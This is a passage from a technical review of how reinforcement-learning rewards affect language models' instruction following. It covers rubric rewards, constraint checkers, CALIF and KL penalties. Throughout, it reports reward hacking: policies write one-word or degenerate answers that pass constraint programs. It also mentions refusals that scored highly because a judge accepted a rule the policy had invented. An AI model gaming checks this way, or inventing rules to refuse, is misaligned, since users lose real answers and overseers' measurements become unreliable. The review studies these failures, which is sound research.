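QUBRIC addresses this problem by changing the prompts before writing the rubrics. A language model turns an open question into a specific scenario, using key points from strong models' answers. For example, a question about safe testosterone levels became one about a powerlifter with a reading of 1,450 ng/dL. Ten of the 13 criteria for the new prompt separated better answers from worse ones. When a model narrowed the same question without key points, the new version required a figure from a named medical guideline. All the sampled answers failed all six criteria, so GRPO had nothing to learn from.

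The new prompts raised the ArenaHard score by 5.5 points over the starting model. But IFEval, which measures instruction following, was still 1.7 points below its starting value, a difference that could be chance, and light rewording of the prompts gave the same score. The redesign also cut the share of "must not" criteria from 7.3% to 1.6%, so it may have avoided the conflict during training rather than taught the policy to handle it.

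The other proposals have evidence only for general quality. Xia and colleagues give each dimension equal weight, so twenty criteria about facts count as much as two about style. They normalize each dimension's scores within the group of sampled answers, as GRPO does for the total score, and then average the results across dimensions. The average ArenaHard v2 score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 67.4 to 72.5. Conciseness held up better, and answers at the end of training were 13% shorter.

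Without normalization, averaging the dimensions scored only 64.8, because dimensions with widely varying scores dominated the average. In medicine, where the rubrics were already better balanced, the method gained just 1.9 points on HealthBench. For chat, the choice of reward made more difference than the balancing. A policy trained on a reward model alone scored 77.1 on ArenaHard, well above any policy trained only on rubrics.

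Rubric dropout removes a random subset of the criteria from the reward at each training step. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. Yang and colleagues designed it to stop a policy from relying on a template that satisfies the same generic criterion every time. They trained Qwen3 8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade the results on separate benchmarks.

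| Benchmark | Training | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| | About half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA (science) | Full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| | About half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline late in training. It hardly changed the best scores, so a developer who stopped training at the right time would get most of the benefit without dropout. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria lowered the late average to slightly below the full rubric's. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them independently, by 0.8 to 2.8 points.

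Most of these figures come from single runs. Yang and colleagues repeated the dropout run in only one setting, a 4B policy on medical prompts. The two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the full rubric, so one of them showed no benefit.

Dropout is also unlikely to resolve a conflict between criteria, because it removes each criterion equally often and so leaves their relative weights unchanged on average. In the summary example, the recommendations would still outweigh the word limit.

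The training judge does not show when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that does not need another judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they calculate how much less likely those answers are under the same policy without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted, and it closely tracked the panel's rubric score in all four runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). The measure showed when to stop with the weak judge, but with the strong judge it kept improving to the end of training, even though the panel preferred the starting model when judging without the rubric.

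## Rule-based rewards: correct answers without constraints, constraints without answers

Most of the rewards described so far came at least partly from a learned judge. Developers also use rewards that a short program computes, either by comparing a final answer with the known solution or by checking constraints. Such a program gives no credit for detail, polish or persuasiveness. If instruction following also erodes under these rewards, erosion does not require a learned judge.

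### Small losses from training on mathematics

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, built MathIF, a benchmark that measures how well models obey constraints while solving mathematics problems. It has 420 problems, from primary school exercises to olympiad questions, each with one to three constraints. The 15 types of constraint include a maximum length, a required language, a ban on commas and a fixed closing phrase. A program checks the constraints, and an answer complies if it satisfies all of them, even if its solution is wrong. Of the 23 reasoning models tested, Qwen3 14B complied most often, on 50.7% of prompts.

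The team then trained four Qwen2.5 models on about 40,000 mathematics problems in three ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 18,000 solutions from a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, including its long reasoning. The second added GRPO after fine-tuning, with a reward for correct final answers. The third used GRPO alone. Each cell below gives the share of MathIF prompts on which the model complied, with its average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks in brackets.

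| Starting model | Before training | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then GRPO | GRPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.0 (1.2) | 7.9 (4.2) | 7.9 (12.5) | 9.5 (14.6) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.0 (13.6) | 7.9 (23.1) | 7.6 (32.8) | 10.5 (28.4) |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 9.3 (18.9) | 7.9 (14.4) | 7.1 (24.7) | 8.3 (24.9) |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 9.8 (20.7) | 8.1 (29.1) | 8.6 (40.7) | 7.9 (32.6) |

Accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 runs, and compliance fell in all 12. Most of the drops are too small to mean much individually, because the sampling error on a score near 10% is about 1.5 points. Only the 7B general model clearly became less compliant. It complied on 67 prompts before training, 33 after fine-tuning and 44 after GRPO alone.

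These results are weak evidence that reinforcement learning erodes instruction following. The starting models complied on at most 16% of prompts, so they had little skill to lose, and some of their passes were probably accidental. Most of the decline came from fine-tuning the models to imitate long solutions. Adding GRPO afterward changed compliance by less than 1 point in every model. When Fu and colleagues ran GRPO alone, with a small extra reward for separating the reasoning from the answer, the 7B model's compliance was 14.5%, close to where it started.

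NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models are a better test of whether a capable model loses its ability to follow instructions, because they already passed more than 80% of IFEval prompts when the mathematics stage of their training began. That stage did not lower their IFEval scores.

### Long reasoning can break constraints without any training

Training on mathematics usually teaches a model to reason for longer, and the added length may itself affect compliance. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues continued GRPO on a 1.5B reasoning model that complied with 17.1% of MathIF prompts, varying only the maximum response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, compliance rose to 19.0% and accuracy on mathematics fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of about 8,000, compliance fell to 14.3% and accuracy rose to 39.8%. Both runs used the same reward, so rewarding correctness does not by itself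 explain the difference, although a gap of 5 points on 420 prompts is only suggestive.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, separated the effect of reasoning from the effect of training. They gave the same models the same prompts with and without an instruction to reason step by step first, without updating any weights. With the instruction, compliance fell in 13 of 14 models on IFEval and in all 14 on ComplexBench, a benchmark whose instructions combine several dependent requirements.

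| Model | IFEval, direct answer | IFEval, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 57.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 |

The figures are the share of individual instructions followed, under the loose check. Llama 3 8B lost 16 points without any change to the model, about as much as the Nemotron-Cascade models lost in their judge stage. A developer who tested a chat model before training and a reasoning model afterwards could mistake this effect for damage from the reward. It does not explain the Nemotron-Cascade losses, because NVIDIA tested each model in the same mode before and after.

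The team read all 541 IFEval cases and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench. Reasoning helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model planned the content at length and then overlooked a simple word limit or a ban on capital letters. It also led models to add seemingly helpful extras, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

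Their proposed explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it generates the next one. They measured the weight on the tokens that state the constraints while the model wrote its answer, averaged across its layers. This average was usually lower when the model had reasoned first. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the drop was larger when reasoning lowered compliance than when it raised it, especially in the early and middle layers.

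Some of this drop occurs because attention weights add up to 1, so hundreds of extra reasoning tokens leave less weight for everything else, whether or not the answer gets worse. The difference between the helpful and harmful cases is more informative, but it is still a correlation.

An experiment by Fu and colleagues gives the explanation some support. When they repeated the constraints at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, Qwen3 32B's compliance on MathIF rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model could therefore still obey many of the constraints it had been breaking.

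Fu and colleagues found lower compliance in answers with longer reasoning, while Li and colleagues found no meaningful relationship. Difficulty may explain part of the disagreement, because harder problems lead to longer reasoning and MathIF compliance was also lower on them. But compliance also fell when Fu and colleagues forced a small model to keep reasoning on the easiest problems by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Unnecessary reasoning may harm compliance more than necessary reasoning does.

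Several simple changes reduced the loss. For example, Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict when reasoning would help, which brought Llama 3 8B back to 69.7 on IFEval. Asking Qwen2.5 7B to review and revise its answer raised its score to 74.3, well above its score without reasoning.

### Constraints on the reasoning itself

A user may also want a model to reason in a particular way, such as in French or within a word limit. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on 300 questions with instructions of this kind. On average, the models followed the instructions 15.6% of the time, compared with 57.3% when the same instructions applied to the final answer. None of them produced reasoning in valid JSON or entirely in capital letters when told to.

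A reward for correct final answers gives a model no incentive to obey such instructions. But Kwon and colleagues did not test the models before their reasoning training, so the models may have scored low because they never learned the skill rather than because they lost it.

Developers can directly train models to follow constraints on their reasoning. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to reward Qwen3 32B for obeying such constraints. Its compliance on the ReasonIF benchmark rose from 13% to 64%. Its accuracy on the same questions without the constraints fell from 96% to 91%, though its score on a set of olympiad problems was almost unchanged.

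Their own method did better. An editor finds the first place where the reasoning breaks the instruction and replaces a word or two, then the model continues from the corrected text. Training on these replacements, with a KL penalty on the text between them, raised compliance to 97% and left accuracy at 95%. *ImpRIF* (2026) also reports substantial gains on five instruction-following benchmarks from reasoning training aimed at complex instructions, so teaching a model to reason does not have to weaken its instruction following.

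### Rewarding constraints alone

A program that checks only constraints gives a good answer and an empty one the same reward if both meet the constraints. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 to follow constraints, its IFEval score rose but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell. The model also got better at following unfamiliar constraints, with its IFBench score rising from 25.5 to 44.6.

The policy kept most of its general ability, so a loss of ability does not explain the lost quality. Its score fell from 84.3 to 83.2 on grade-school mathematics and from 68.7 to 66.4 on a broad test of knowledge. It could still solve problems when the prompt had no constraints, but sometimes did not attempt them when the prompt had several. In one example, the user asked which price cut would maximize a flower shop's profit, and wanted at least 972 words and a list of keywords. The policy kept repeating the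 keywords in bold instead of working out the price.

A high IFEval score does not guarantee good answers. They also applied constraint training directly to a Qwen2.5 7B base model, which had never learned to answer requests. It scored 87.8 on IFEval but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.3 on the mathematics test.

Pyatkin and colleagues then added a learned judge back to the reward. An answer that satisfied at least some of its constraints gained 1 point if a reward model scored it above 7 and lost half a point if not. Tülu 3's AlpacaEval 2 score fell only slightly, from 33.5 to 31.6, and its IFEval score still rose to 86.1. However, its IFBench score reached only 30, so most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints disappeared.

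Goldstein and colleagues tracked the decline in quality during training. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on the constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues released, and a program gave full reward only when an answer met all of them.

| Training step | Median length of answers | High-scoring answers under 30 words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 114 words | Not given |
| 180 | 28.5 words | 28.5% of all answers |
| 390 | 18 words | 38% of all answers |

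By step 180, the reward had reached its maximum. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The policy wrote only "China" and received full reward.

Short answers easily satisfy many constraints. A one-word answer cannot repeat a word, contain a comma or exceed a length limit. A judge's score usually favors longer answers, which conflicts with word limits. Here the preference is reversed because of the choice of constraints. A training set made up mostly of minimum lengths would favor padding instead, as in the flower shop example.

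Goldstein and colleagues also trained the same model with a reward that included content. Each task was to write a document on a given topic, and a judge model checked whether each section covered the required points. Median length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no answers under 30 words scored highly. Because these tasks differed from the other training set in format and topic, the team also tested a version with ordinary prompts and no outline. Answers still did not collapse, which suggests that the content reward prevented it, although the topics still differed from those in the other set.

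The effect on other instruction-following benchmarks was small. On AdvancedIF, which uses criteria that experts wrote by hand, the score fell by 1.8 points after training on constraints alone and rose by 0.9 with the content reward. On ComplexBench, the changes were −0.8 and +0.3. The content reward raised the IFEval score by only 1.1 points, compared with 5.2 for constraints alone, so it was better at protecting quality than at teaching precise compliance.

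### Released models that obey more and answer worse

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same trade-off in released models. They compared three pairs of checkpoints from OLMo 3, an open model family, before and after reinforcement learning with program-based rewards. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint satisfied more IFBench constraints but gave worse answers to the underlying requests. The training also covered other tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewarding constraints.

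Similarly, among leading models from 2026, those that satisfied more IFBench constraints tended to get lower ratings from three judge models, which rated how well the answers served the request. DeepSeek V4 Pro received 9.33 out of 10 for its answer to one request. When the user added that the answer must contain exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and received 2.00, but the program that checks the constraint counted this as a success. The models differ in their training, so this comparison cannot show that constraint training caused the pattern.

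The team trained five configurations of Qwen3 and Tülu 3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on constraints alone. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but the average quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

The judge graded each answer against the request without its constraints, so some loss of quality was unavoidable. A ban on repeating words, for example, usually makes an answer worse. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the starting model had already satisfied the constraints, so complying did not require a worse answer there.

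The reward on each prompt does not easily explain this fall. All fully compliant answers to a prompt earn the same reward, so the ideal policy would leave their average quality unchanged. Most likely, the policy learns to write minimal answers on hard prompts and then writes them on easy prompts too.

### The likelihood bonus in CALIF

Yoon and colleagues propose a way to protect quality without another judge. Write x for the request, c for its constraints and y for the answer. By Bayes' rule,

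p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The first factor measures whether the answer satisfies the constraints, which a program can check. The second is how likely the answer would be if the user had made the same request without constraints. A reward based only on constraints leaves out the second. For example, the one-word answer "China" satisfies the constraint but is an unlikely reply to a request for a chapter of history.

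Adding the second factor to the reward as a fix led the policy to repeat highly predictable phrases. The factor was measured as the average log-probability per token under the starting model. The policy's answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

Their method, CALIF, therefore rewards a range of likelihoods instead of the highest ones. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without. The average log-probability of each answer, given the request alone, sets the two ends of the range:

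- Below the range, an answer keeps its ordinary reward, which is the share of constraints it satisfies.
- Within the range, it also gets a bonus of 0.1 if it satisfies at least one constraint.
- Above the range, its reward is 0.

Suppose the prompt is again "summarize this report in under 100 words, no bullet points", and the range runs from −1.5 to −0.9. With invented log-probabilities, four answers would score as follows:

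| Answer | Log-probability per token | Constraints satisfied | Reward | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95-word summary | −1.2 | 2 of 2 | 1.1 | +0.98 |
| One word | −6.0 | 2 of 2 | 1.0 | +0.75 |
| 120-word summary | −1.0 | 1 of 2 | 0.6 | −0.17 |
| One phrase, repeated | −0.3 | 2 of 2 | 0 | −1.56 |

The one-word answer still has a large positive advantage in this group. The bonus matters more once most answers comply. If all four answers satisfied both constraints and two fell within the range, the two within the range would get an advantage of +1 and the other two −1, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The bonus therefore has its strongest effect when a reward for constraints alone would score all the answers equally.

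Across the five configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 27.0% to 34.6% and left quality at 4.59. This gain was less than half of what rewarding constraints alone achieved. Tightening the KL penalty was a worse compromise. On Qwen3 1.7B, a weight of 0.05 restored the original quality but raised compliance by less than 1 point, while CALIF raised it by 6.6.

The team also used three benchmarks in which a judge checks answers against written criteria. These give nine measures for each of the five configurations, or 45 comparisons with the starting models. CALIF beat the starting model in 40 of them, while training on constraints alone did so in only 14. The comparisons are not independent, since measures from the same benchmark tend to be correlated, but the contrast is large. Three of CALIF's five losses were on the usefulness and accuracy of answers, and all three were under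 1 point.

Training on constraints alone lowered this usefulness score in every configuration. It fell by 8 to 10 points in models that answered directly, but by only 1 to 4 points in models that reasoned first. NVIDIA's researchers had suggested the opposite, that models that don't reason are less likely to satisfy a checker with poor answers. The two kinds of models were also trained with different learning rates and length limits, so reasoning may not explain the difference.

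Yoon and colleagues also preserved quality when they replaced the likelihood bonus with a bonus for high scores from a 30-billion-parameter learned judge. Tülu 3's quality rating was 5.43 with the judge, compared with 5.23 with CALIF. The judge had an advantage because it used the same grading instructions as the final evaluation. CALIF did better on the other ten measures for Tülu 3 and on most of them for Qwen3 4B.

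### Obeying a rule without being able to state it

A narrow reward can also affect a model's descriptions of its learned behavior. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The prompts never mentioned the ban. Agarwal trained one set of models with supervised fine-tuning on corrected recipes and another with GRPO. The GRPO reward was the share of the five ingredients missing from the recipe, and the KL penalty weight was 0.04.

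| Measure on 100 new dishes | Before training | Fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out all five ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Names ingredients it would avoid (average out of 5) | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Says a professional chef would use at least one of the five | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The trained models obeyed the ban but rarely named the banned ingredients when asked what they would avoid. The starting model had no ban to report, so its score of 0.48 reflects ingredients it happened to name. The change in what the models said about other cooks is clearer evidence of damage. The starting model said that almost all traditional recipes in the test used at least one of the five ingredients, but after GRPO the model usually left all five out of its description.

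Agarwal attributes this to a reward that penalizes the words in any context. The policy satisfied the reward by learning to avoid saying "butter" instead of learning a rule about its own recipes. Supervised fine-tuning did less damage, probably because the model also imitated the rest of a complete recipe.

Agarwal then tried rewarding the model for leaving banned ingredients out of its own recipes and including them when describing a chef's. The two rewards conflicted, and the model ended up using the ingredients almost everywhere. Adding 20 examples in which the model listed its banned ingredients did not help the fine-tuned models either.

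The models still had some access to what they had learned. When asked which ingredients they would use, they gave answers that predicted the contents of their recipes with 88% accuracy. The experiment covers one model and five ingredients, and models may handle constraints stated in the prompt differently from a ban they have to infer.

### Where a learned judge makes a difference

These experiments show that spillover and over-optimization can both occur without a learned judge. When a program rewarded recipes without butter, the model stopped mentioning butter in answers that the program never scored. Policies trained on constraints alone earned more reward while their answers got worse.

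Score conflict does not require a learned judge either. In MathIF, adding constraints lowered the number of problems solved for 21 of the 23 models. If a developer trained on such prompts and rewarded only correct solutions, answers that ignored the constraints might earn more reward, and compliance would then fall. Fu and colleagues did not test this, because their training problems had no constraints.

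They also found that fewer answers were both correct and compliant than were only correct or only compliant, and took this as a sign that the two goals conflict. This is weaker evidence, since the same pattern appears by chance when both rates are low. One of their models solved 36% of problems and complied on 22% of prompts. If correctness and compliance were unrelated, 8% of answers would be both correct and compliant, 28% would be only correct, and 14% would be only compliant.

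A policy can exploit what a checking program leaves out, but it cannot change a correct program's result on the constraint being checked. A correct word counter will not pass a 150-word answer as under 100 words, however the policy writes it. A learned judge can be misled about the constraint itself. The refusals that earned top scores from gpt-oss-120b worked because the judge accepted a rule that the policy had invented.

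The size of the loss also suggests that the judge's reward caused it. In the experiments with program-based rewards, no model that already obeyed most constraints came close to losing the 14 to 21 points that Nemotron-Cascade lost on IFEval. Reinforcement learning on a narrow reward is therefore unlikely to explain the whole loss, and a conflict between the judge's preferences and the constraints remains the better explanation. However, mathematics problems are unlike IFEval's prompts, so training on them had less opportunity to affect how models follow instructions in those prompts.

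## Distance from the starting model and the penalty that limits it

Reinforcement learning often does little damage to a model's other abilities, and two studies link this to how close the policy stays to the starting model. Their results are the best evidence against expecting erosion of instruction following. They also seem to support using a KL penalty. But Nemotron-Cascade's models lost 14 to 21 points on IFEval during the judge stage, which used on-policy training, a method both studies found to be safe.

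### Less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5 3B on three new tasks: math problems, chemistry questions and calls to software tools. For each task, they trained some copies with supervised fine-tuning and others with GRPO, using the same prompts. The GRPO reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

They measured forgetting on six benchmarks unrelated to the new tasks, including IFEval and tests of common sense, general knowledge and programming. Because the results depend on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs that each method achieved. With GRPO, the earlier abilities stayed nearly constant as accuracy on the new task rose. With supervised fine-tuning, gains on the new task came with substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics.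 Larger models did not avoid this, as fine-tuned models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off on the chemistry task.

The comparison used each method's best runs, so a badly tuned GRPO run could cause more forgetting. The trade-off curves also average the six benchmarks, so a 12-point loss on IFEval alone would lower the average by only 2 points.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

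Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model, measured on the new task's prompts, predicted forgetting. In their language models, a quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method.

They tested the relationship more thoroughly on an image network small enough to train hundreds of times. They first trained it on two tasks together, using 500 images for each. In one, the network named items of clothing. In the other, ParityMNIST, it was given a handwritten digit and could answer with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. They then trained the network on ParityMNIST alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

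Many different policies are perfect at this task. One fine-tuning run taught the network to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit, which was far from its original habits. Reinforcement learning left it free to use any correct digit. The two methods forgot different amounts at the same accuracy, but their results fell on a single curve when plotted against KL divergence. Other measures of change predicted forgetting less well:

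| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL(π₀ ‖ π), averaged over the starting model's answers | 96% |
| KL(π ‖ π₀), averaged over the trained model's answers | 93% |
| Total variation between the answer distributions | 80% |
| Change in the network's weights (three measures) | 34–58% |
| Change in its internal activations (two measures) | 52–55% |

The first two rows differ because KL divergence depends on the order of the models. Lambert notes that people often call it a "distance", although formally it is not one. The first row's version is large when the trained model stops giving answers that the starting model often gave. A KL penalty uses the second row's version, which predicted forgetting almost as well as the first.

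Another experiment supports the idea that the final distribution of answers matters more than the training method. For each image, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which perfectly accurate distribution of answers was closest to the starting network's, then used it to label the data for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting networks forgot even less than those trained with reinforcement learning. It remains unexplained why a larger divergence on one task should harm performance on another.

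### Why on-policy training stays close

GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning mainly in that it trains on the policy's own answers and lowers the probability of bad ones. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four algorithms on the chemistry task to separate these effects, and found that training on the policy's own answers was the important difference. An algorithm that trained only on the policy's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while one that used both good and bad answers from other models behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

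Like Müller and Cayci, Shenfeld and colleagues proved that idealized on-policy training converges to the highest-scoring policy closest to the starting model. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the starting model answers correctly with probability p, this policy is

π(y) = π₀(y) / p for correct answers, and 0 for wrong ones

Its KL divergence from the starting model is −log p, where p is the probability that the starting model was right. If p is 40%, the divergence is 0.92 nats. Neural networks do not fully meet the conditions of the proof.

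As in case (a), the relative probabilities of the correct answers stay the same, and so does the share of them that meet a word limit. The training signal also disappears once every sampled answer is correct.

Training on a learned judge's score can remove both protections. If no two answers have the same score, the policy with the highest expected score always gives the single top-scoring answer. The starting model might write a particular 100-token answer with probability exp(−100), so a policy that always gives that answer would be 100 nats away from the starting model. GRPO also rescales small differences in score, so it can keep changing the policy after all the answers have become good. Real runs stop well before this extreme, but the proof for right-or-wrong rewards gives no reason to expect them to stay close to the starting model.

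### Instruction following among the tasks

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, made a similar comparison using four Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on three tasks, all with right-or-wrong rewards:

- following verifiable constraints like IFEval's, with 13,000 training prompts
- answering general knowledge questions from MMLU, with 12,000
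- Countdown, which asks for an equation that reaches a target number, with 10,000

They trained the model on one task for two passes over the data, then tested it on the other two tasks, on harder mathematics problems and on two safety benchmarks. The table gives the larger models' average drop across these five tests, where a negative number is an improvement. The fine-tuned models were trained on answers from Llama 3.3 70B.

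| Training task | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuning | Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 27.8 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| MMLU | 38.5 | −0.2 | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Countdown | 36.4 | −0.5 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Instruction following is one of the five tests averaged in the last two rows. A 20-point loss on it would have added 4 points to the average drop, so GRPO could have caused such a loss only if gains on the other tests had offset it. This is good evidence that on-policy training on an unrelated task, with a right-or-wrong reward, leaves instruction following mostly intact.

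Chen and colleagues also attribute the difference to on-policy data. Their GRPO runs used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05, but removing the penalty changed little, except in Llama models trained on constraints. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler on-policy algorithm, learned the new tasks less well than those trained with GRPO but usually forgot almost as little.

Fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting when the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass, so the data did not have to come from the latest version of the model. This method matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on correct answers that the starting model had written before training still caused severe forgetting.

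The Llama exception may come from a conflict between tasks. Training on constraints rewards a model for doing what the prompt asks, while the safety benchmarks include harmful requests that it should refuse. This conflict could explain why the 3.4-point drop was the largest for GRPO in the table, and why the penalty mattered there. Chen and colleagues do not report the drops for each benchmark, so this explanation is untested.

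They also found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues did, with a correlation of 0.52 across the two smaller models, three tasks and three training methods. Qwen2.5 1.5B reached a KL divergence of 34.9 when it learned Countdown with GRPO, and lost 0.9 points on the other tests. When it was fine-tuned on its own answers to MMLU questions, it reached a divergence of only 3.0 but lost 14.0 points. Shenfeld and colleagues compared runs on the same new task, which may partly explain the disagreement. Developers therefore cannot rely on one safe level of divergence for every kind of training.

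### When on-policy training forgets more

Chen and colleagues used a simple simulation to explain why on-policy training forgets less. The target distribution had two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. If the policy also had two peaks, on-policy training moved one of them to the new task and left the other almost unchanged. Training on samples from the target took probability away from the old peak, which lowered the overlap with old knowledge by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

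The result reversed when the policy had only one peak, which had to move from the old position to the new one. Overlap with old knowledge fell by 0.70 with on-policy training and by 0.64 with the alternative. Even with two peaks, on-policy training began to cause forgetting when the new task was further from the policy's starting point.

Chen and colleagues consider two peaks more realistic for a language model, which can answer chemistry questions in one way and chat requests in another. A judge that prefers answers that exceed the word limit creates a situation more like the single peak. Answers that exceed the limit and answers that obey it compete on the same prompt, so one kind can become more likely only if the other becomes less likely. The simulation used bell curves, not language models, so it illustrates this possibility but doesn't show how often it occurs.

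### Why Nemotron-Cascade lost more

Three differences could explain why Nemotron-Cascade's judge stage did so much more damage than the runs in these two studies: its reward may have conflicted with the old behavior, its prompts were closer to IFEval's, and it may have trained for longer. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate these explanations because it reports IFEval scores before and after two stages of reinforcement learning. The model is much larger than most in this research, with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token.

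| Stage | Reward | Prompts | Change in IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade, judge stage | Reward model | Chat | −14 to −21 |
| Nemotron-Cascade, mathematics stage | Correct answers | Mathematics | +1 to +3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, first stage | Mainly correct answers | Reasoning problems | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, second stage | Correct answers, with reward models added late | Reasoning, then also general requests | +5.2 |

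None of these stages had a strong KL penalty. Nemotron-Cascade used none, and DeepSeek-R1 used a weight of 0.001.

Training length alone does not explain the loss. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models to predict which of two papers had more citations. They trained for one pass over about 720,000 pairs, far more data than Chen and colleagues used. Scores on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning changed by −0.5 to +0.6 points for Qwen3 4B and by −1.5 to +0.4 for Qwen3 30B. Some older models changed more. Qwen2.5 7B lost 5.6 points on graduate-level science questions, and Llama 3.1 8B gained 7.2 on a general knowledge test.

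However, this result provides little evidence about erosion. The researchers tested the judge itself, Scientific Judge, which they had trained with a right-or-wrong reward and a KL penalty weight of 0.03. They then used its verdicts to train a separate policy, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas, with a penalty weight of only 0.001. They did not run these five benchmarks on Scientific Thinker, and none of the benchmarks measures instruction following. They prompted Scientific Thinker to write only a title and an abstract of moderate length, so compliance with those instructions would have been a natural test.

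Similar prompts are not enough to cause a loss either. DeepSeek-R1's second stage included general requests, and its IFEval score rose. The design of its reward model may be one reason. Guo and colleagues trained it on 66,000 comparisons whose preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall, which should weaken a preference for long answers. The model that made these comparisons was given ArenaHard's grading instructions, which include following the user's instructions as part of being helpful. But the second stage also included new instruction data and exact rewards for reasoning problems, so the reward model may not have caused the improvement.

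Conflict between the reward and the old behavior is still the best-supported account, because it also explains why instruction following rose under one reward model and fell under another. The evidence is indirect, because the training stages also differed in other ways. Prompt overlap probably matters because it gives the judge more chances to reward responses that violate instructions. In Rufus-Air, for example, instruction following got worse when training used prompts whose constraints the reward model could not assess.

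The length of the judge stage probably affects how much instruction following is lost, since a conflict has more effect as optimization continues. The judge stages that avoided erosion were much shorter than Nemotron-Cascade's, but they also differed in other ways. Testing saved checkpoints from a single judge stage on IFEval would show how the loss grew with training.

The two studies and the Nemotron-Cascade result are therefore compatible. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues mostly measured spillover, where the reward did not depend on the old behavior. On-policy training seems to keep spillover small, but it does not prevent a score conflict. As in case (b), a conflict can lower compliance sharply while the policy stays close to the starting model.

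### What a KL penalty can and cannot protect

A KL penalty limits the model's average divergence from the starting model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents the training objective as an average of both the score and this divergence over the training prompts.

Suppose 1% of the training prompts contain a word limit. The starting model obeys 90% of these limits, and the trained policy obeys 10%. Sorting the answers into those that obey and those that violate gives the smallest divergence that could produce this change:

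0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.9) + 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.1) = 1.76 nats

Any other change to the answers would add to this figure. But averaged over all the training prompts, the loss of compliance contributes only 0.018 nats to the distance from the starting model.

At β = 0.1, the penalty for this loss lowers the objective by 0.0018 points. If the same weight update raises the score on each of the other 99% of prompts by 0.002 points after penalties, the objective still rises, even when the judge scores the new answers to the word-limit prompts the same as the old ones.

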